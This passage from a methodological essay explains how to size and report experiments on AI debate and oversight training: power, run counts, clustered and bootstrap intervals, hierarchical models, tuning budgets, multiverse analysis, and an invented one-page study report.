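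When a study has low power, the real effects that reach significance look too large. Suppose debate training is two points better, the standard deviation is three points and a study has three runs per method. The standard error is 2.4 points, so even if the researchers know the standard deviation exactly, only a measured lead above 4.8 points is significant, which is more than twice the true lead. The study has 13% power, and the average significant lead is about six points, three times the true one. *The statistical properties of RCTs and a proposal for shrinkage* (2020) also found a median power of 13% in a collection of clinical trials, with an exaggeration of about 2.9 times. At still lower power, even the direction of a significant effect is unreliable. *A Practical Guide to Interpret a Randomized Controlled Trial* (2026) cites a calculation by Gelman and Carlin for a study with 6% power,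 in which significant estimates are 9.7 times too large on average and 24% have the wrong sign.

An exaggerated estimate can lead a replication to use too few runs. A second team that expects a six-point lead would plan six runs per method, but detecting the true two-point lead takes 37. With six, the replication would have about an 18% chance of detecting it, and a failure might look like evidence that the original effect never existed.

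### When the full-scale run can happen only once

Repeating the largest training runs is often impossible, and requiring 17 of them would end most research on large models. This objection is strongest for the frontier models that oversight methods are meant for. It is weaker for much of the published work, which uses models that cost hundreds or thousands of dollars to train.

Transcripts from one run are enough to show that training can produce a behaviour, such as the critic's habit of praising solutions before attacking them, but not how often it does. One run can also support claims about the particular model it produced, given enough test questions. Verma adds that one run is enough for measurements whose noise is visible within it, such as processing speed over repeated batches. But one run can't support claims that training improves accuracy or that a method is stable, because these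 depend on variation between runs.

A single run of each method can also provide evidence of a very large difference if other experiments provide a value for B, the standard deviation across runs. To be significant, the difference must exceed 1.96 × √2 × B, or about 2.8 × B, which is 8.3 points if B is three and 13.9 if it is five. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 4 × B.

For smaller effects, researchers can repeat the experiment with small models and confirm the result once with a large one. Suppose eight small runs per method give an average lead of 12 points, and scores for the same method vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points. If scale makes no difference, a new pair of runs should show a lead between 2 and 22 points 95% of the time. The team publishes this range before training one large model with each method. A lead inside the range supports the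 small-scale result, and a negative lead would count strongly against applying it to large models. If the small-scale lead were only five points, the range would run from −5 to +15, and one large pair couldn't confirm even which method is better. At $250 per small run and perhaps ten times that per large run, the study would cost about $9,000.

Results may well depend on model size. Kirchner and colleagues' prover–verifier game worked with small verifiers but not with one as large as the prover. The small runs should therefore cover at least two model sizes, to show whether the effect grows or shrinks with size. *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (2026) similarly checks whether a split of the training budget between two stages that works well at one model size also works at another, and reports the answer separately for each of three seeds.

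### Recommended minimums

The numbers below are recommendations based on the calculations in this section, not established standards in the field. Unless otherwise noted in the table, they are chosen to give 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Claim | Recommended minimum |
|---|---|
| Training can produce a certain behaviour | One run with published transcripts, and preferably a second seed |
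| One finished model is three points more accurate than another | About 1,500 shared questions with four answers each |
| A training method is better by twice the standard deviation between runs | Six runs per method |
| A training method is better by one standard deviation | 17 runs per method |
| Training collapses less than 10% of the time | 29 runs without a collapse (95% confidence) |
| A protocol makes one fixed model judge ten points more accurate | 155 to 350 shared questions, depending on how often the verdicts differ |
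| A protocol helps model judges in general by five points | About 17 unrelated pairings of debater and judge |
| A protocol raises human accuracy from 60% to 70% | 350 judges per protocol with one verdict each, or 75 with eight each |
| A training method still works at a scale where only one run is affordable | Six to eight runs per method at each of two smaller sizes, then one large run per method with a published prediction |

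## How to report uncertainty and sensitivity

Even a study with enough runs and questions can report error bars that omit some of the variation. Suppose a team trains a model by debate four times and tests each trained model on the same 400 mathematics questions. It samples five answers per question from each model, 8,000 in total. The four runs score 78%, 71%, 75% and 72%, an average of 74%. How uncertain is that average?

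### Four intervals from the same 8,000 answers

The naive binomial interval treats all 8,000 answers as independent. The standard error is then √(0.74 × 0.26 / 8,000), or 0.5 percentage points, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of ±1.0 percentage points.

But the 20 answers to each question tend to be right or wrong together. To account for this, the team averages the 20 answers to each question and calculates the clustered interval from the 400 averages. If these have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error is 30/√400, or 1.5 points, and the interval is ±2.9 points.

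This interval still treats the four trained models as the only ones that matter. A two-level bootstrap also lets the runs vary:

1. Draw four runs at random with replacement, for example runs 1, 1, 3 and 4.
2. Draw 400 questions with replacement, and use the same questions for all four drawn runs.
3. Average the scores of those runs on those questions.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

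The result is about ±4.0. An easy mistake in the second step is to draw different questions for each run. Difficult questions in one run then cancel easy ones in another, and the interval shrinks to about ±3.1. That is too narrow, because all four models took the same test and an unusually easy set of questions would have raised all their scores together.

Even the correct bootstrap gives too narrow an interval here, because it has only four runs to resample. If runs were the only source of noise, that interval would contain the true average only about 81% of the time. The t-distribution handles this better. The variance between runs is 10 and the variance between question averages is 900, so the standard error is √(10/4 + 900/400), or about 2.2 points. With so few runs, the multiplier rises from 1.96 to about 2.2, which gives an interval of ±4.8 points.

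| Method | What it allows to vary | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Naive binomial | Answers, as if all were independent | 73.0–75.0% |
| Clustered by question | Questions and answers | 71.1–76.9% |
| Two-level bootstrap | Runs, questions and answers | 70.0–78.0% |
| t-interval | The same, with a correction for having four runs | 69.2–78.8% |

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how badly the bootstrap can fail when there are few clusters, meaning groups of test problems with a common source. When 100 mathematics problems came from ten templates, resampling the templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. When 40 programming tasks came from two software repositories, the intervals contained it 53% of the time. With one repository they never did, because resampling a single cluster cannot capture variation between clusters.

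Qiu's remedy is to estimate the correlation within clusters from other data and widen the naive interval to match. On the ten-template test, the naive standard error was 3.4 points and the correction multiplied it by 2.77. That gives 9.4 points, close to the measured 9.2, and the corrected intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time. (The correction did worse for a score that counts a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds.)

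A study with only one training run could borrow an estimate of between-run variation from earlier experiments in the same way. On these 400 questions, the ordinary clustered interval for a single run would be about ±3.2 points. Adding a borrowed between-run standard deviation of three points would widen it to about ±6.7. This is less reliable than measuring the variation, but more honest than assuming there is none.

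### Hierarchical models when runs are few

A hierarchical model estimates the different sources of variation together. A simple one for this experiment is

log-odds that run r answers question q correctly = μ + a_r + b_q

where the log-odds of a probability p are log(p / (1 − p)), μ is the overall level, a_r is how much better or worse than average the run is, and b_q is how easy the question is. The model assumes that the run effects come from one bell curve and the question effects from another, and it estimates the width of both. The width of the first curve is the between-run standard deviation on the log-odds scale.

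Such models use partial pooling, which pulls noisy estimates towards the group average. Suppose human judges are right 75% of the time on average, their true accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, and one judge gets all eight debates right. Accuracy measured over eight verdicts has a standard error of about 15.3 points, so the judge's own record gets a weight of 10² / (10² + 15.3²), or 0.30. The estimate of the judge's true accuracy is then 75 + 0.30 × 25, or 82.5%, instead of 100%. With 80 verdicts, the weight would rise to 0.81.

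*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) used this approach for a randomised trial in which some novices had help from a language model. Its final model included a term for each participant's skill and pooled information across five laboratory tasks. The researchers also fitted versions that treated the tasks separately, and chose the final model by comparing how well each version predicted data left out of the fit.

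For training runs, the main benefit of a Bayesian hierarchical model is that it can include earlier evidence about how much runs vary. That evidence enters as a prior, a probability distribution assigned to an unknown quantity before seeing the new data. The four runs in the example are compatible with a true standard deviation from 1.8 to 11.8 points, so the prior will strongly affect the result. It is best to publish the interval under at least two priors.

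A default prior could be too narrow, as a published example shows. In *HiBayES*, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for hierarchical models, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) analysed an AI model that scored about 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning, a gap of 1.8 in log-odds. Yet the prior for the spread between the two domains had a scale of only 0.1, as if a gap that large were nearly impossible. The data included thousands of answers, which was enough to override the prior. Four training runs would not be enough, so the same prior on the run effects could make an unstable method look stable.

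### Differences and ratios

A comparison should have its own interval. Suppose the team also trains four baseline models without a critic, which score 72%, 69%, 70% and 73%. Their mean is 71%, so debate's 74% is 3 percentage points higher.

If the baseline's question averages vary as much as debate's and the team treats the two tests as independent, the questions contribute a standard error of 2.1 points to the estimate of debate's lead. But both methods answered the same questions, so the team can subtract the baseline's average from debate's on each question. If the 400 differences have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their mean is 1.0 point, and the interval for debate's lead is +1.0 to +5.0 points. Miller recommends this paired analysis for comparing finished models and also suggests publishing the correlation between the two models' scores.

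Pairing by question doesn't account for variation between training runs, however. The variances between runs are 10 and 3.3, which add 10/4 + 3.3/4 to the variance of the difference. The standard error rises to 2.1 and the interval becomes −1.8 to +7.8. The paired interval supports the claim that these four debate models beat these four baseline models. For a claim about debate training, the right interval is the wider one, which includes zero.

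Ratios need even more care. If a model trained on the correct answers scores 77%, debate has recovered (74 − 71) / (77 − 71), or 50% of the performance gap. The denominator is as uncertain as the numerator, and a small change in it can move the ratio a long way. Fieller's method handles this by testing every possible value of the ratio and keeping those that fit the data. For a candidate value g, it checks whether

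(method − baseline) − g × (ceiling − baseline)

is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

With a single ceiling run and a borrowed standard deviation of three points, the six-point gap has a standard error of 3.1 points. The gap might be zero, and the resulting interval for the ratio starts at −13% and has no upper limit. Three more ceiling runs with the same average and spread would narrow it to between −12% and 134%. An ordinary "± standard error" around 50% would hide how uncertain the ratio is. If the gap is less than about four times its standard error, a study should publish the three accuracies with their intervals and omit the percentage.

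### The interquartile mean and collapsed runs

The interquartile mean, which Agarwal and colleagues recommended for reinforcement learning, drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. For example, eight runs might score 12%, 70%, 71%, 72%, 74%, 75%, 75% and 78%. The one collapsed run pulls the ordinary mean down to 65.9%. The interquartile mean is 73%, the average of 71%, 72%, 74% and 75%.

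When a study covers several tasks, researchers put the scores on a common scale and pool them before dropping the extremes. The stratified bootstrap then resamples the runs separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the data. This works with few runs per task if there are many tasks. For example, three runs on each of 26 Atari games give 78 runs in total. With only three runs on a single set of mathematics problems, the stratified bootstrap would be as unreliable as any other bootstrap. It also treats the tasks as fixed, so its interval doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

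The interquartile mean has a more serious drawback for oversight research. In the example, it removes the collapsed run entirely, even though a one-in-eight chance that the judge's supervision fails may be the study's most important result. A single figure can show the mean, the interquartile mean and every individual score.

### Published guidance and its disputes

Miller's recommendations for testing language models are a reasonable starting point. Miller recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions and clusters with every score, and analysing differences question by question. Miller also warns against lowering a model's temperature to reduce noise. If the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, then at temperature zero it will get each question either always right or always wrong, which triples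 the variance between questions. The total noise is unchanged with one answer per question and increases with several.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, object to Miller's intervals because they rely on a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer questions. For a perfect score, the formula gives an interval of zero width. In the first New York University pilot on code, judges were right in all ten consultancies, so the normal interval runs from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, runs from 72% to 100%.

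They also point out that scores such as judge MCC are not averages, so the usual formula doesn't apply. Instead, they add one to each of the four counts (true and false positives and negatives), draw thousands of plausible sets of proportions from the corresponding Dirichlet distribution, and calculate the score for each. For the judge in the first section's example, with 100 verdicts and an MCC of 0.22, the interval runs from about 0 to about 0.5, which is only weak evidence that the judge is better than chance.

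In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations of clustered questions, only the intervals from a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had accurate coverage at every sample size. That model had an advantage in the main simulations, because the data came from the same distributions it assumed. When the researchers changed those distributions, it generally still did no worse than the normal approximation.

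Luettgau and colleagues go further and argue that error bars and t-tests of Miller's kind can't handle small, nested datasets. The slides for a 2025 talk, *Measuring LLM Effectiveness*, similarly call Miller's paper "not wrong statistically, but very myopic" and recommend generalized linear models, a long-established family that includes the hierarchical model above. However, Luettgau and colleagues treat two models as equivalent if one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's, which is unsafe. If one interval runs from 40% to 90% and the other from 60% to 65%, the first model could still be 25 points better. A claim of equivalence requires an interval for the difference between the models that stays within a margin chosen in advance.

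In January 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for comments on a draft guide to benchmark testing, introduced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In February, NIST published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026). It distinguishes accuracy on the questions in the test (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on all similar questions (generalized accuracy). In tests of 22 language models, hierarchical statistical models usually gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simple averages did, but they required more assumptions.

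In the invented debate data, the accuracy of those four models on exactly those 400 questions has an interval of about ±0.7 points, while the average accuracy of debate training has an interval of ±4.8. The naive interval of ±1.0 is therefore too wide for the first quantity and far too narrow for the second.

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, gives the most practical advice. It recommends that evaluators report intervals, run several trials per question, record every setting they try and check model judges against human judgments on a representative sample. It also recommends using separate questions for tuning and for the final result, typically with 70–80% for tuning. At that split, a debate study that needs 1,000 test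 questions would need 3,300 to 5,000 in all, though the guidance says the absolute number matters more than the percentage.

### Equal tuning budgets

An uncertainty interval describes how results vary when the experimental choices stay the same. Sensitivity analysis varies those choices to see how the results change. It should start with tuning, because a method that was tuned more than the methods it is compared with has an unfair advantage.

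Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed publishing the best result a team should expect after a given number of trials. Order the N results from worst to best and call them v₁ to v_N. The expected best of k random trials is

Σ v_r × [(r/N)^k − ((r − 1)/N)^k]

with the same weights as in Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n selection. Suppose a team tries five settings for each method. Debate scores 60%, 64%, 68%, 73% and 77%, while the baseline scores 69%, 70%, 71%, 72% and 73%.

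| Trials per method | Debate, expected best | Baseline, expected best |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.4% | 71.0% |
| 2 | 71.8% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 75.3% | 72.6% |

When debate and the baseline have the same number of trials, debate loses with one trial, ties with two and wins with five. Its expected lead is 2.7 points with five trials each, but would be 4.3 points if the baseline had only one.

The best of several noisy runs scores well partly by luck, so the team should retrain the winning settings with new seeds and exclude the tuning runs from the main result.

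Equal tuning can also mean several things. Debate has more settings than single-model training, such as the critic's prompt and word limit, so the same number of trials covers them less thoroughly. Debate runs may also take more computing time. If a researcher has spent a month improving the debate prompts, the trial count leaves out that tuning. A study should state the number of trials, the computing time and the amount of prompt work for each method.

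*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (Adkins, Bowling and White, 2024) introduces a measure of how much a method depends on tuning. It compares the method's average score when each task has its own best settings with its best average score when all tasks share the same settings. The table shows this comparison for invented scores at three word limits.

| | 50 words | 100 words | 150 words |
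|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 76 | 74 | 69 |
| Code | 60 | 66 | 70 |
| Average | 68 | 70 | 69.5 |

Tuning each task separately gives an average of (76 + 70) / 2, or 73, while the best shared limit gives 70, so the sensitivity is three points. Adkins and colleagues found that some changes to PPO that improve its performance also make it depend more on tuning. This measure is especially relevant to oversight because a developer who lacks correct answers for a new task can't tune a method for it by checking accuracy.

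### Running the analysis under every reasonable choice

Multiverse analysis carries out the same analysis under every reasonable combination of choices and publishes all the results. Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues introduced the name in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (2016), a psychology paper about decisions in data processing. An oversight study should vary at least these choices:

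| Choice | Reasonable alternatives | Needs new training? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A judge from another model family | Yes, unless it only rescores finished debates |
| Prompts | Two or three wordings for each role | Yes for the players, no for rescoring |
| Word limits | 50, 150 and 600 words for the critic | Yes |
| Turn order | Either side first, with and without a rebuttal | Usually |
| Learning rate | A quarter of the usual value, and the usual value, for both methods | Yes |
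| Task | Mathematics, code, and stories hidden from the judge | Yes |
| Stopping point | The last step, a step fixed in advance, or the best step on separate questions | No, if the team saved the models |

A team that has saved its models and transcripts can run some sensitivity checks without any more training. For example, it can combine three stopping points, two judges for rescoring, two ways of counting unreadable verdicts and two question sets (all questions, or only those whose answers someone has checked) to get 24 analyses. If debate leads in 22 of them, the result doesn't depend much on these choices. But because all 24 analyses use the same runs, those 22 are not independent confirmations.

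Changing the judge can affect results more than rerunning the same judge. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings of two models, such as a newer version beating an older one. Twelve held in every rerun of the main judge, but only eight held for every judge that evaluated them. Ayyagari recommends rerunning each judge at least five times, publishing an interval for the flip rate, and reporting results from more than one judge.

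Testing every combination of choices is expensive when each one requires new training. Two judges, two prompts, three word limits, two turn orders, three learning rates and two tasks make 144 combinations. At $250 per run, training debate and a baseline once per combination would cost $72,000. Changing one choice at a time requires nine combinations and would cost $4,500, but it misses interactions like the one between reward scaling and value clipping in PPO.

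A random sample of combinations is a good compromise. The team draws 12 of the 144 and trains both methods once on each, for $6,000. If debate's true lead varies between combinations with a standard deviation of five points, and training seeds add 4.2 points of noise to each comparison, the average lead has a standard error of √(25 + 18) / √12, or 1.9 points. This design estimates how well debate does for a team that makes different but sensible choices. It can't reliably show which choice matters most, so any pattern that appears needs more runs to confirm it.

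### Separate results before pooled ones

A paper should report runs with different settings separately before averaging them. Suppose two debate runs with a 50-word limit beat the baseline by six points, and two runs with a 150-word limit lose to it by two. The average is a two-point lead, which neither setting produced, and a team that allowed 150 words would do worse than the baseline.

Pooling also makes the noise impossible to interpret if all four runs have different settings, because their standard deviation mixes the effects of settings and seeds, and no analysis can separate the two. Kenton and colleagues write that pooling their debate runs "increases statistical power", and they checked that the runs behaved alike. A plot with one labelled curve per run would let readers make the same check. A pooled average is then useful if the claim concerns the whole range of settings and the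 interval is calculated from the number of runs rather than the number of answers.

### Costs, messy results and checklists

The strongest objection to testing more settings is the cost, because money spent on a second judge or a new word limit could instead pay for more seeds of the main comparison. A team that can afford only six runs would do better to run three seeds of each of its two methods than to try six different configurations. It can still do the free part of a multiverse analysis and limit its claim to the settings it tried. Even the international network's guidance leaves open which practices evaluators with few resources should prioritize.

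Another worry is that a multiverse analysis produces results too varied to summarise. Sometimes this happens because the analysis includes choices no one would sensibly make, such as a judge that can't follow the debate or a learning rate at which nothing trains. The team should therefore write down the acceptable choices before it sees the results. If debate's lead still ranges from −8 to +12 points, that is an important finding about the method that a single average would hide. The team can then publish the range, the share of combinations in which debate leads, and a main result for the one configuration it named in advance.

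Checklists are easy to satisfy without improving the experiment. The conference checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) sensibly asks authors to state which source of variation their error bars capture and whether the bars are standard deviations or standard errors. But researchers with only one training run can still answer "yes" to the question about error bars by resampling their test questions. *evalci* (2026) presents its Python package as a convenient way to calculate clustered and paired intervals, since "every routine it implements is decades old", but no package can account for variation between training runs if the data contain only one run.

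A better requirement is for papers to state in one sentence whether the interval applies to these models on these questions, these models on similar questions, or new runs of the same method, so that readers can compare that scope with the claim in the abstract.

### A one-page report for an imaginary debate study

The study below is invented. It uses eight runs per method and 1,000 questions, which was the best design for the $6,000 budget in the previous section. It also includes extra runs for tuning and sensitivity. All ranges are 95% intervals.

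| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | With this judge and a 100-word critic, debate training produces more accurate mathematics solutions than training without a critic |
| Fixed in advance | Main comparison, 100-word limit, training step 100, exclusion rules |
| Models | 30-billion-parameter writer and critic with shared weights; 8-billion-parameter judge that never trains |
| Tuning | Six settings per method, one run each, on 300 separate questions; two days of prompt work per method; winners retrained with new seeds |
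| Matched settings | Same learning rate, number of writer updates and writer prompt; no mention of a critic in either writer prompt |
| Debate runs | 77, 74, 79, 72, 76, 75, 78, 73%; mean 75.5%, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| Baseline runs | 70, 73, 68, 72, 71, 69, 74, 63%; mean 70.0%, standard deviation 3.5 points |
| Main result | Debate leads by 5.5 points (+2.0 to +9.0), paired by question |
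| What the interval covers | New training runs and similar questions; not new judges, tasks or settings |
| Judge MCC | Debate 0.48, baseline 0.31; difference 0.17 (0.05 to 0.29) |
| Ceiling | Three runs trained on correct answers: 79, 80, 81%; debate recovers 55% of the gap (29% to 76%, counting variation between runs only) |
| Stopping point | Lead of 5.5 points at step 100 and 4.1 points at the best step on separate questions |
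| Second judge | Lead of 3 points (−3 to +9), four new runs per method |
| Word limits | 50 words: lead of 4 points (−1 to +9); 150 words: −2 points (−7 to +3); three new debate runs each |
| Failed runs | None of eight debate runs collapsed, which is compatible with a collapse rate of up to 37% |
| Not tested | Human judges, other tasks, larger models, longer training |
| Cost | 45 training runs at $250 each, or $11,250, plus the questions |
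| Public files | Code, seeds, prompts, every answer and verdict with its run and question number, and all discarded settings |
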